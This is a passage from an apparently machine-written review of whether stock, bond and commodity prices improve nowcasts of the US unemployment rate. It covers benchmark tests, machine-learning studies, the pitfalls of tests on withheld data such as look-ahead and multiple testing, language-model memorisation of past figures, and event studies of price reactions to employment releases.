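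| Indicator | At quarter's end | 10 days before | 20 days before | 40 days before | 60 days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1992 to 2019** | | | | | |
| Interest-rate spread | −0.025 | −0.026 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.029 |
| Share-price volatility | −0.296 | −0.385 | −0.142 | −0.100 | −0.118 |
| Credit spread | −0.023 | −0.016 | −0.011 | −0.018 | −0.011 |
| Activity index | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.152 |
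| **1992 to 2020** | | | | | |
| Interest-rate spread | −0.571 | −0.555 | −0.527 | −0.517 | −0.392 |
| Share-price volatility | −0.862 | −0.979 | −0.770 | −1.441 | −1.528 |
| Credit spread | −0.039 | −0.033 | −0.030 | −0.057 | −0.194 |
| Activity index | −0.162 | −0.426 | −0.898 | 0.047 | −0.983 |

All three market indicators did worse than the benchmark at every horizon and in both periods. The two spreads made almost no difference before the pandemic. Share-price volatility made the estimates noticeably worse, especially when the model used prices up to the end of the quarter rather than stopping 60 days earlier.

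This benchmark was also weak, yet the market indicators did not improve on it. The survey appears in the middle month of the previous quarter, so its forecast for April to June dates from February and is four and a half months old by the end of June. By then, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has already published the rates for April and May, two of the three months in the average. Anyone nowcasting the quarter then would use those rates, and a test against such a forecaster would be much harder.

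The activity index did better than the market prices, at least before the pandemic, but part of its advantage is artificial. Its vintages begin only on 30 November 2008, so for the first 67 of the 112 quarters up to 2019 the test had to use values that the Philadelphia Fed calculated later from revised data. Market prices are not revised, so they had no such benefit.

Adding the four quarters of 2020 to the test period lowered the average scores sharply. For the averages to drop this far, the activity index must have averaged about −9 per quarter in 2020 at the end-of-quarter horizon, and share-price volatility about −17. Chuliá and colleagues point out that the activity index still beat the benchmark with data up to 40 days before the quarter's end, with an average score of 0.047. But the same calculation gives about −2.6 per quarter in 2020 at that horizon, so the positive average comes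 entirely from the earlier years.

Their study did not test share returns, so it does not settle whether share prices themselves help estimate the unemployment rate. Volatility usually rises when share prices fall, but it also rises when investors are merely uncertain.

*Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* uses a mixed-frequency regression to estimate monthly unemployment from daily signals in Reddit posts throughout the month. The same design with share prices instead of posts would come close to the ideal test of daily prices if it also used data vintages, which the Reddit study did not.

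### Machine-learning studies

More flexible models could find patterns in prices that a linear equation misses. In *U.S. Unemployment Rate Prediction by Economic Indices in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Zhao and Hou tried a neural network, a random forest and a generalized linear regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Four of Zhao and Hou's six inputs are share indices: the NASDAQ 100, the NASDAQ Composite, the Wilshire 5000 and Japan's Nikkei average. The other two are the volatility index that Chuliá and colleagues used and an index of economic uncertainty related to the share market.

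This study relies on share prices more than any other here, but its design cannot show that they improve a nowcast. Zhao and Hou deliberately left out past values of unemployment and compared the three models with one another. Last month's rate is the best single predictor of this month's, so a model without it can look accurate and still do worse than a forecast of no change. The inputs also overlap heavily, since the NASDAQ 100 is made up of the largest non-financial companies in the NASDAQ Composite, and the Wilshire 5000 includes nearly all the American companies in both. A single huge spike in unemployment also dominates the pandemic data.

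Kim's *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine Learning Regression Models* compared seven models on US data. The abstract lists equity indices among the inputs and job openings as one of the two most influential predictors, but neither appears in the paper's table of thirty inputs. The table's only series from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, is a house-price index. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether share prices help predict unemployment.

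Many of Kim's inputs would also have been unavailable for a real nowcast. Youth unemployment and part-time employment come from the same household survey as the unemployment rate and are published with it. The row for March 2021 includes economic growth for the first quarter, but the government published the March unemployment rate in early April, and its first estimate of GDP comes out about a month after a quarter ends. Weekly jobless claims are among the few inputs that a forecaster would have had. A few others hardly vary, such as the retirement age for women.

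The random forest had the lowest error of the models, with a mean squared error of about 0.018 at best, or an RMSE of about 0.13 percentage points. That is higher than the no-change benchmark's RMSE of 0.087 in the year to November 2026. The periods are not directly comparable, because Kim's data include part of the recovery from the pandemic, when unemployment moved faster, but the paper reports no simple benchmark for its own period. With thirty inputs and at most sixty months of data, some flexible model was likely to do well on a short test.

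*Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (Abbouchi, Davila and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to forecast changes in employment by industry one week ahead. Its inputs are official figures on employment, hours, pay, unemployment, job openings, hires and separations, but no share prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes job openings about a month after the unemployment rate for the same month, so a nowcaster could use only openings from earlier months.

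The weekly data have a more serious problem. The official figures are monthly, and Abbouchi and colleagues interpolated the weeks between them. If manufacturing employs 12,760,000 people in one month and 12,800,000 in the next, straight-line interpolation gives 12,770,000, 12,780,000 and 12,790,000 for the weeks between. Anyone who knows the first two of these values can extend the line to get the next month's official figure before it is published. This look-ahead helps explain why the network's average percentage error was 26.7 percent, compared with 166 percent for a no-change forecast.

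### What other daily data add

Economists have tested daily data more carefully for GDP. In *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013) built a daily nowcasting model for the United States and tested it on real-time data. It is a factor model, which assumes that many economic series move together because a few unobserved forces drive them. Whenever a new figure comes out, the model revises its GDP estimate according to how far the figure differs from the model's prediction and how informative that series usually is.

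They included monthly and weekly series along with daily financial prices, and found that the financial prices did not make the GDP nowcast more accurate. The model also produces a daily index of economic activity, which explained most of the movement in GDP but much less of the daily movement in the S&P 500. It did explain the slow movements of share prices. Share prices are therefore related to the economy over long periods, but most of their daily movement has little to do with current output.

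Prices had a better chance of helping to estimate GDP than unemployment. The first US GDP estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends, with no official monthly figure in between, whereas the unemployment rate comes out within days of the month's end and forecasters already have the previous month's rate. Unemployment might still respond to markets differently from GDP, so this result is only indirect evidence about unemployment.

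Bock (2018), in *Quantifying macroeconomic expectations in stock markets using Google Trends*, found that daily data on internet searches can improve a forecast of the monthly unemployment rate. Bock re-estimated each model on the previous 36 months and forecast US unemployment for the following month. The baseline model had a mean squared error of 0.036. Adding the number of Google searches for "laid off" lowered it to 0.027, and adding searches for "jobless" lowered it to 0.033. The larger of these improvements reduced the root mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.16 percentage points.

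Some of these gains may come from picking the best of many models. Bock tried 34 models with search data, and five were significantly better than the baseline at the 10 percent level, when about three would be expected by chance. Two of the five were also significant at the 1 percent level, though, which would rarely happen by chance alone. The baseline was also rather weak. Its RMSE was 0.19, compared with 0.153 for the no-change benchmark in the test by Xiao and colleagues, although the periods differ. Even so, people who have lost their jobs do search for such terms, so these searches are closer to what the household survey measures than share prices are.

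The most recent evidence comes from the live test by Zhao and colleagues, in which language models could look up any market price. The test did not isolate the contribution of prices, but commodity news may have moved one inflation nowcast. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of US consumer price inflation for March jumped from about 2.7 to about 3 percent. That morning, a government report had shown a larger fall in gasoline stocks than expected, and that afternoon the Federal Reserve published minutes that mentioned upside risks to inflation. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the size of the jump was consistent with the effect of gasoline on the consumer price index.

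Gasoline has a known weight in consumer prices, so a forecaster can use simple arithmetic to estimate how a change in fuel prices will affect inflation. The unemployment rate has no such component, so a forecaster using oil or share prices has to estimate how firms will change their hiring and when. This may be part of the reason the same models did no better than the consensus on the labour market.

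## How a test on withheld data can mislead

A test on withheld data is meant to imitate real forecasting. At least eight faults can spoil the imitation, and most of them make prices look more useful than they are. Rosnick found that Farmer's first test lacked a proper benchmark, but having one protects against only some of these faults.

### Series that drift

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) measured how often unrelated drifting series appear related. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series where each value equals the last one plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. They regressed one on the other and tested whether the relation was significant at the 5 percent level. The test should have found a relation in about 5 of 100 pairs, but it found one in 76 of 100. With five unrelated predictors, it found a relation in 96 of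 100 cases, and the average R², the share of variation that the equation explains, was 0.59. When they used changes instead of levels, the test found a relation with a single predictor in 8 of 100 cases, and the average R² was 0.004.

A random walk wanders up or down for long stretches, so 50 values contain only a few separate movements, and the movements of two series often line up by chance. The usual test treats the 50 values as independent evidence. Granger and Newbold calculated that the t-statistic would have to exceed 11.2, rather than the usual 2, to be significant.

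The same thing happens with real data. Reed College's textbook chapter *Regression with Stationary Time Series* relates attendance at American League baseball games to US GDP per person. The R² is 0.939 in levels and 0.005 in yearly changes.

Unemployment moves slowly, so a high R² in levels says very little about a nowcast. Suppose that over a test period the rate varies around its average by 1.5 points and typically changes by 0.15 points a month. The no-change benchmark then has an R² of

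$$1 - \left(\frac{0.15}{1.5}\right)^2 = 0.99.$$

One share-price model has a high R² of 0.95, but its typical error is 0.34 points, more than twice the benchmark's. When the same forecasts are scored on monthly changes, their R² is −4, so they are much worse than predicting no change.

The usual remedy is to model changes rather than levels. Granger and Newbold did not consider this a universal cure and suggested comparing models in levels with models in changes. A model in changes ignores any real long-run relation between two series. An equation for the level is also fairly safe if it includes last month's rate, because the other variables then have to explain only what last month's rate does not.

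### Test months with their neighbours in the training data

In many machine-learning studies, researchers withhold observations at random. With monthly unemployment, this lets a model estimate a withheld month from the months before and after it. The US rate was 8.3 percent in February 2009, 8.7 in March and 9.0 in April. If a random split withholds only March, a model that averages the other two months gets 8.65 and misses by 0.05 points. A forecaster in March 2009, who had rates only through February, would have missed by 0.4 points with a no-change forecast.

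Stock, gold and oil prices together can almost identify the month, even if the model never sees the date. In March 2009 the S&P 500 spent most of the month below 800 while gold cost around $900 an ounce, a combination that occurred only in early 2009. If March is withheld, a random forest given these prices will group it with February and April and predict something close to the average of their unemployment rates. It may have learned nothing about how prices relate to jobs, and it will do badly when the neighbouring months are missing from its training data, as they always are when it predicts the next month.

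Cross-validation, which withholds each part of the data in turn, can have the same problem. Babii and colleagues explain that the ordinary version is valid for a model that predicts a series from its own past, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, the training months contain information about the error in the test month, and the method fails. They describe a version that also leaves out the months on each side of the test month. With a gap of three months, a test on March 2009 would drop December to February and April to June from the training data. The nearest remaining months would be November 2008, at 6.8 percent, and July 2009, at 9.5 percent. Using their midpoint, 8.15 percent, as the estimate for March would miss by 0.55 points.

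Babii and colleagues use the gap to choose a model's settings. When testing the model, a forecaster should go further and train it only on months before the one being predicted, because a forecast made in March 2009 could not have used that July's rate.

### Figures that nobody had yet

Look-ahead in a test often comes from the dates in a database. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, dates each monthly figure to the first day of the month it describes. The unemployment rate for March 2020 is therefore dated 1 March, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics published it on 3 April. A program that looks up the latest rate as of 31 March will get the March rate, which it is supposed to forecast.

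In *QuantConnect Idea Streams #2*, an exercise for a company whose software tests trading strategies, Melchin (2021) used unemployment to predict the price of share funds, the reverse of estimating unemployment from prices. Melchin moved each unemployment figure to roughly the date of its publication, trained a linear regression on all but the last five data points and tested it on those five. For a fund of smaller companies, the R² was 0.87 on the training data and 0.78 on the withheld points. Melchin found both values quite sensitive to the adjusted dates and wrote that a realistic result would need the actual publication dates.

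Five points are also too few for a reliable test. If the 0.78 is a squared correlation, the correlation is 0.88, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. The equation related a price level to the level of unemployment, so drift in the two series could explain much of the fit. Melchin had also switched to the smaller-company fund after seeing that it fell 24.1 percent in the latest downturn, while the S&P 500 fund fell 15.4 percent. From 2005 on, a trading rule based on the direction of unemployment earned slightly less for its risk than holding the fund did.

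Even with correct dates, a test can mislead if it uses values that have since been revised. The Bureau's seasonal factors for a past month depend partly on the same month in later years, so today's figure for March 2022 reflects data from 2023 onwards. The revisions are usually a tenth of a point or less, but share prices could improve the estimate by less than a tenth. A test can avoid this problem by using vintages, the values as they stood at the time, for both the unemployment rate and every revised input. The St. Louis Fed archives old vintages in ALFRED.

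Publication lags also leave the latest data uneven, a problem called the ragged edge. On 5 November 2026, the day before the October rate came out, a forecaster had that day's share prices, jobless claims into late October and the unemployment rate only up to September. A spreadsheet with one complete row per month hides these gaps, and a model trained on it uses figures that would not yet have been published. Cohen, Mantoan and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting using regression on signatures*, describe a common solution, filling each gap with a forecast from that series' own past. Their own method accepts gaps and irregular dates directly, and they report that it performed strongly in nowcasting UK unemployment. With any method, the test has to recreate the gaps for every simulated date.

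### Where to cut the data and how much to keep

Suppose a researcher has monthly data from January 1990 and starts testing in January 2010. There are three usual ways to estimate the model:

- With a fixed window, the researcher estimates it once, on the 240 months from 1990 to 2009.
- With an expanding window, the researcher re-estimates it every month on everything since 1990, so the forecast for December 2019 uses 359 months.
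- With a rolling window, the researcher also re-estimates it every month, but always on the latest 240 months.

Dropping old data helps if the relation between prices and unemployment has changed, but otherwise it makes the estimated coefficients less accurate. Estimating one more coefficient from $n$ months raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly $1/n$. A price with a correlation of 0.2 with the unpredicted part of unemployment would lower the squared error by 4 percent if its coefficient were known. Estimating the coefficient from 36 months adds back about 2.8 percent, which removes most of the gain, while estimating it from 240 months adds back only 0.4 percent. If the correlation is 0.1, the gain is 1 percent, so adding the price makes forecasts from a 36-month window worse.

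Researchers have no agreed way to choose the size of the estimation window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies of exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and others that used between 42 and 104 quarters. They warn that a researcher may try many windows and report the one that worked, or may pick a single window arbitrarily and miss a relation that another would have revealed. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, describe the practical choice as one between the last thirty years of data and the last ten, and note that forecasts are often quite sensitive to it.

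The date when testing starts also matters. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated what happens when someone tries every starting point between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the data and reports the best result. With one useless added predictor, the improvement appears significant at the 5 percent level 15 percent of the time. Late starting points add most to this risk, and searching only between 80 and 90 percent produces false findings more than 10 percent of the time.

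In their stock market example, the result depended on where the test period started. They tested whether the credit spread between BAA and AAA corporate bonds helps to predict monthly returns on the S&P 500, using data from 1926 to 2010. Test periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s gave p-values below 5 to 10 percent, while those starting earlier or later showed no significant improvement. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which looks significant, but after a search over starting points the smallest p-value must be below 0.013 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The dividend yield passed this stricter test, with a smallest p-value below 0.001.

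The simplest way to avoid choosing a split date or estimation window because it gives a favorable result is to fix both before seeing any results, and to report several alternatives as well. Rossi and Inoue instead calculate the test statistic for a range of windows, take the largest value or the average, and compare it with a threshold that accounts for trying many windows. Hansen and Timmermann found that a test is more likely to detect a real relation when the withheld period starts early, because there are then more forecasts to evaluate.

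### Trying many predictors on the same withheld data

Withheld data protect against overfitting only the first time they are used. A researcher who sees a poor result, changes the model and tests it again on the same data has begun to fit the model to those data as well.

It is easy to try twenty predictors without noticing. Five prices, such as shares, oil, gold, copper and corporate bonds, each measured over a week, a month, a quarter and a year, already make twenty. If none has any value, each still has a 5 percent chance of passing a test at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

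$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

| Useless predictors tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

When many prices are tested on the same withheld data, a useless one can pass by chance. Prices tend to move together, so this is somewhat less likely than it would be if they were independent, but the best performer can still look convincing. With ten years of monthly withheld data, the best of twenty useless predictors would typically have a correlation of about 0.19 with the unpredicted part of unemployment, which is almost exactly what one would hope for from a price that really helped.

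Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that a test on withheld data offers no more protection than a test on the full sample against a researcher trying many models and reporting only the best one. After the test, the researcher knows how each model did on the withheld months and can keep experimenting before publishing. The same bias can arise unintentionally if twenty economists each test one predictor and only the one who succeeds publishes.

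A researcher who has counted the models tested can tighten the significance threshold. For 20 models, dividing 5 percent by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25 percent for each, which keeps the chance of at least one false finding at about 5 percent. The econometrician Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000 is less strict when the predictors overlap, because it estimates how well the best of the whole set would do by luck. Neither method can account for models that researchers tried but didn't report.

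### One recession can decide the result

Economists commonly judge whether one model's errors are significantly smaller than another's with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, they subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's, so that a positive difference $d_t$ is a gain for the model. The test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{P}},$$

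where $\bar{d}$ is the average gain, $P$ is the number of forecasts and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gains, adjusted for any tendency of neighbouring gains to be alike. A value above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose two models tie in every quarter except one, when share prices produce a gain of $G$. The average gain over the $P$ test quarters is $G/P$. The standard deviation is about $G/\sqrt{P}$, so the standard error of the average is also about $G/P$. The test statistic, which is the ratio of the two, is therefore about 1 however large $G$ is, and a single success can never be significant on its own. With $k$ equal gains in separate episodes, the statistic is about $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes four of them to reach 2.

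Four gains in a row during one recession also give a value of about 2 if we compute $\hat\sigma$ as if they were independent, but the value falls back to about 1 if we fully account for their clustering. Farmer's changes model may be an example, since its most impressive gains came in the four quarters after Lehman Brothers failed.

Monthly data do not solve the problem, because most months contain little change to predict. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of 147 months accounted for 41 percent of the squared monthly variation in US consumer confidence. Unemployment is even more concentrated in a few months. In the test by Brave and colleagues, April 2020 alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the squared error of a benchmark that predicts no change.

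The Diebold–Mariano test also relies on an approximation that works only with many forecasts. In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction that shrinks the statistic in small samples. For 20 forecasts made four quarters ahead, a value of 2.0 becomes about 1.65, and the 5% significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.09.

The other weakness arises with nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. A univariate model is the share-price model with the price coefficient set to zero. If prices are useless, the larger model will tend to forecast slightly worse, because it estimates a coefficient whose true value is zero. The statistic then no longer follows the usual distribution, and *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) calls tests of this type unsuitable for nested comparisons. Clark and McCracken developed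 tests for this case in 2001.

The average gain also doesn't show when a model fails. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats each period's gain over the benchmark like an investment return and divides the average gain by the volatility of the gains. If the gains are uncorrelated over time, this ratio is the Diebold–Mariano statistic divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. In forecasts of US GDP growth one quarter ahead, several machine-learning models had larger average gains than professional forecasters, but the professionals rarely failed badly and did much better on measures that penalise bad episodes.

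A useful way to check a share-price nowcast is to chart its accumulated gain in accuracy over time. If the line is flat except for one jump in 2008 or 2020, the test provides only one piece of evidence, however many months it covers. A researcher should also report results that exclude the pandemic, as well as average absolute errors.

### Relations that change

A model can do well in a properly run test on withheld data and still fail afterwards because the economy has changed. The term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates, was the best market indicator in Chen and Zhang's data up to 2007. Central banks then cut short-term rates to about zero and began buying bonds to lower long-term rates.

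Kuosmanen and Vataja (2025), in *Predictive Power of Key Financial Variables During the Unconventional Monetary Policy Era*, tested how well the spread and share returns predicted GDP growth, not unemployment, in this period. They forecast two, four and eight quarters ahead, made the first forecast from the first quarter of 2009, and re-estimated the models on an expanding window of data starting in 1997. The table gives each model's RMSE for 2009 to 2019 divided by that of a univariate model, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

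| Quarters ahead | US, term spread | US, share returns | Euro area, term spread | Euro area, share returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.91 |

The spread between long and short interest rates had become useless or misleading. Kuosmanen and Vataja explain that when the short rate is stuck at zero, only the long rate can move the spread. A central bank that buys bonds then narrows the spread while loosening policy. In earlier decades a narrower spread was a sign of tighter policy, so a model trained on those decades treats the loosening as tightening.

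Share returns kept some predictive value, lowering the RMSE by 3 to 13 percent. This is encouraging, but it concerns growth over half a year or more and a single period of policy. In 2019, Kuosmanen, Vataja and Rahko had found less favourable results in a larger set of countries, where zero interest rates made share returns much worse at predicting GDP growth. Including the pandemic also raised the univariate model's US error two quarters ahead from 0.61 to 2.75 percentage points, so a few quarters again dominate the longer test.

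No test on past data can rule out a future change in the relationship between prices and unemployment. A researcher can report results separately for several periods and check whether the price coefficient keeps its sign and rough size. A rolling window adapts to a change only after enough new data have come in.

### Language models that remember the answers

A language model may have seen the withheld figures in its training text, because newspapers and websites often repeat the unemployment rate. Splitting the data by time does not help if the model's training ended after the test period. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for past values of economic and financial series and often got them back almost exactly. Hiding identifying details and telling the model to respect a cut-off date did not prevent this.

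In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), the model Kimi-K2 Instruct was told not to use data after 15 November 2005, but it often referred to later developments, including a cycle of interest-rate cuts and stress in the financial system. The paper attaches a false date to the data and checks whether the forecast changes. Forecasts often differed strongly between real and false dates.

Leaving the date out of a model's inputs may not stop it from recognising the period. Lin and colleagues found that the model behind their simulation of consumer confidence could often do so from undated inputs. Share, oil and gold prices identify March 2009 in much the same way. They argue that this did not explain their results, because the simulation beat a no-change forecast by the most in the months whose confidence index the model could not recall.

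How much memory improves a forecast is less certain. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared modern open models with models trained only on text from before a fixed date. The models were first asked about past GDP growth, given only a date. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even models that could not have known the answer scored up to 0.64, because they had picked up general patterns about dates and eras. Most modern models scored higher and recalled which years had strong growth. In real-time nowcasts of GDP, however, every estimated advantage from such knowledge was too small to detect with the number of observations available, though the true advantage may not be zero. An improvement from share prices would be just as hard to detect, so the effect of memory could easily be mistaken for one.

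*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes asking the model to recall whether each past figure went up or down, then testing whether its forecasts are better where its recall is better. Models trained only on older text avoid lookahead bias more directly. Otherwise, the clean solution is a live test like the one by Zhao and colleagues, which collects every forecast before the figure exists.

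### A protocol for a share-price nowcast

Before designing a test, a researcher has to decide whether to ask if share prices contain any information about the coming rate or if adding them improves forecasts. The answers can differ, because a price can be informative and still make forecasts worse if its coefficient is hard to estimate.

A test on withheld data is a poor way to detect whether prices contain information about unemployment. Inoue and Kilian show that in many practical cases a test on the full sample is more likely to detect a real relation, because splitting the data leaves out some of the evidence. For example, suppose the true correlation between a price and the unpredicted part of unemployment is 0.15. The test statistic is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of months. It is about 3.3 with forty years of data, which is clearly significant, but only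 about 1.6 with the last ten years alone, which is not. Diebold drew a similar conclusion on his blog from Hansen and Timmermann's results. In the cases they study, simulated forecasting greatly reduces the power to detect a real relation and brings no extra benefit.

The argument is a good one as long as the full-sample test also uses vintages and allows for every predictor tried. It does not answer a forecaster who wants to know whether the relation still holds. A combined procedure would look like this:

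1. Define the target as the unemployment rate first published for each month, and the forecast date as the close of trading on the day before the release.
2. Write down one price variable before looking at any results, such as the percentage change in the S&P 500 from one reference week to the next.
3. Build a benchmark from past changes in unemployment and jobless claims, then add the price variable to the same equation. Keep the consensus as a second benchmark.
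4. For each date, use only vintages that existed then, with the gaps that a forecaster would have faced.
5. Test the price coefficient on the full sample. If the researcher tried other variables, tighten the threshold accordingly.
6. Forecast month by month with an expanding window, starting after the first ten years. Report a ten-year rolling window as well, whichever does better.
7. Compare the errors with a test designed for nested models. Give the RMSE and the average absolute error, with and without 2020, and plot the accumulated gain.
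8. Freeze the equation and publish each new forecast before the release.

The last step, forecasting live, is the only one that rules out every form of hindsight, but it is slow. If the true correlation is 0.2, it would take about sixteen years of live forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Live forecasts reveal a bad model much sooner, and one whose typical error is twice the benchmark's would usually stand out within a year.

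## What prices do at the moment of release

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the employment report at 8:30 a.m., share and bond prices often jump within seconds. Traders who already knew the figures would have no reason to change their prices then, so a jump means that prices at 8:29 did not reflect all of the news. Economists use event studies to measure how prices responded to the published figure. A nowcast does the reverse and estimates the figure from prices, but event studies also indicate how much of the figure was already reflected in prices.

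### The window and the surprise

The basic equation is

$$R_t = a + b\,S_t + e_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the percentage change in a price during a short window around release $t$, $S_t$ is the surprise, and $b$ is the price's response to it. Researchers use the surprise because traders have already acted on whatever they expected. They keep the window short because other news moves prices too. The S&P 500 typically moves by about 1 percent on a release day but by only about 0.1 percent in five minutes, so a response of 0.2 percent is hard to see in daily data and obvious in five-minute data.

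The size of a jump does not show how much traders already knew. If shares jump by 0.1 percent after a surprise, traders may have known nothing and care little about unemployment. Or the news may justify a 0.4 percent move, three-quarters of which traders had already priced in. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to look at price movements before the release.

### Why bad news often raises share prices

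The best-known event study of the unemployment rate is *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News* (Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan, 2005). According to a review by Castaldo (2005), it covers every announcement from February 1957 to December 2000. Surveys of forecasters do not go back that far, so Boyd and colleagues estimated the expected change from past unemployment, industrial production, the Treasury bill rate and the spread between BAA and AAA corporate bonds. They also tried share returns, but these predicted unemployment poorly.

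"The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News" found that news of rising unemployment on average raises share prices when the economy is expanding and lowers them when it is contracting. On 6 December 1974, during a recession, the government reported a jump in unemployment from 6.0 to 6.6 percent, and the S&P 500 fell by about 3.6 percent around the announcement. On 3 August 1984, during an expansion, the government reported a rise from 7.2 to 7.5 percent, and the index gained 5.4 percent.

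Boyd, Jagannathan and Liu (2006), in *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News, Stock-Bond Return Correlations*, repeated the test on 391 announcements from 1972 to 2004. The table shows their estimates as the percentage change in price when the announced unemployment rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the equation predicted.

| Price and window | Contractions | Expansions |
|---|---|---|
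| S&P 500, day before the release | −0.15 | +0.07 |
| S&P 500, day of the release | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| S&P 500, both days | −0.29 | +0.14 |
| Ten-year government bond, both days | −0.03 | +0.08 |

The two-day responses of share prices are statistically significant in both phases, but the bond response is significant only in expansions. Fitting the same equation to data from 1962 to 1995 gave similar share responses, −0.28 and +0.10.

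To explain the changing sign, they use a standard formula for the value of shares:

$$P = \frac{D(1+g)}{r + \pi - g},$$

where $D$ is the current dividend, $g$ the expected growth of dividends, $r$ the long-term interest rate and $\pi$ the risk premium. If shares cost 25 times their dividend, a fall of 0.04 points in the interest rate raises their price by about 1 percent, and an equal fall in expected growth cancels the gain. News of higher unemployment tends to lower both, since investors expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates and companies to earn less.

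Bond prices help separate the two forces because government bonds pay a fixed amount whatever happens to profits. In expansions, the bond response in the table implies that the ten-year interest rate fell by about 0.011 percentage points. With shares at about 28 times dividends, the average in expansions up to 1995, that fall alone would have raised share prices by 0.30 percent. They rose by 0.14 percent, so lower expected profits or a higher risk premium must have offset about half of that gain. In contractions, bond prices barely moved, so lower interest rates did little to offset the worse outlook for profits.

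### Reading unemployment back out of share prices

The changing sign is a serious problem for inferring the coming figure from share prices, because a rise the day before a release may mean that traders expect unemployment to go up or to go down. Pooling all 391 months, regardless of the business cycle, would give a two-day response of only about 0.05 percent for each 0.1 points, because the opposite response in contractions cancels much of the response in expansions.

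Even in expansions, when the direction of the relationship is known, the signal is weak. Boyd and colleagues' figures for 1972 to 2004 imply a correlation of about 0.12 between Thursday's share return and the surprise in Friday's unemployment rate. A 1 percent rise in share prices on Thursday would therefore raise the forecast by about 0.02 percentage points, and using Thursday's returns this way would reduce the typical error by less than 1 percent. Some of the correlation may only reflect jobless claims, which now come out on Thursdays and which the equation used to calculate the surprise omits.

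A forecaster also has to know which phase the economy is in. This test uses the phases set by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which usually dates a recession months after it begins. Even the correct phase does not always determine whether good economic news raises or lowers share prices. The recession ended in June 2009, but good news continued to raise share prices until at least March 2014. Kurov, Sancetta and their co-authors, whose study of price movements before releases appears below, attribute this to the fact that few investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates soon, whatever the data showed. In 2020 and 2021 the relationship reversed. Unexpectedly high jobless claims coincided with gains of about 0.3 percent a day in the main share indices, although interest rates were close to zero for most of that time.

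Contracts that pay out on the unemployment figure itself avoid this ambiguity, because their prices do not depend on what the figure means for profits or interest rates.

### Does only expected unemployment matter?

Gonzalo and Taamouti (2017), in *The Reaction of Stock Market Returns to Unemployment*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the event studies. They used monthly S&P 500 returns from January 1950 to September 2014. They split each monthly percentage change in the unemployment rate into an anticipated part, which an equation predicts from the previous fifteen monthly changes, and an unanticipated part, which is the rest.

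An ordinary regression showed no significant effect of either the anticipated or the unanticipated part on share returns. In tests that also detect nonlinear relations and effects on parts of the range of returns other than the average, only the anticipated part from one month earlier had a significant effect. The effect was significant from the 35th to the 80th percentile of returns, where an anticipated rise of 1 percent in the rate, such as from 5.00 to 5.05 percent, went with a monthly return about 0.25 percent higher. In the months with the lowest returns, the estimated effect was negative but not significant.

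Gonzalo and Taamouti did not detect an effect of surprises, which is consistent with the event studies. They did not separate expansions from contractions, so the opposite responses partly cancel. They also measured returns over a whole month, and a reaction of 0.1 or 0.2 percent is a tiny part of a monthly return. With unemployment at 6 percent, the pooled response in the 2006 study would appear in their regression as a coefficient of about 0.03. They estimated 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.05, so their data cannot distinguish a response of the size found in event studies from no response.

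The effect of the anticipated part is harder to explain. The anticipated part depends on unemployment figures that investors saw before the month began, so prices should already have reflected it. Gonzalo and Taamouti point to the Federal Reserve, which tends to cut interest rates when unemployment is high, and lower rates raise share prices. But investors can foresee many of those cuts too. Investors may also demand a higher return for holding shares when the economy is weak, which would produce the same pattern even if prices adjust without delay. Under either explanation, the anticipated part doesn't improve a nowcast, because it comes entirely from past unemployment, which a univariate model already includes.

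### Price movements before the release

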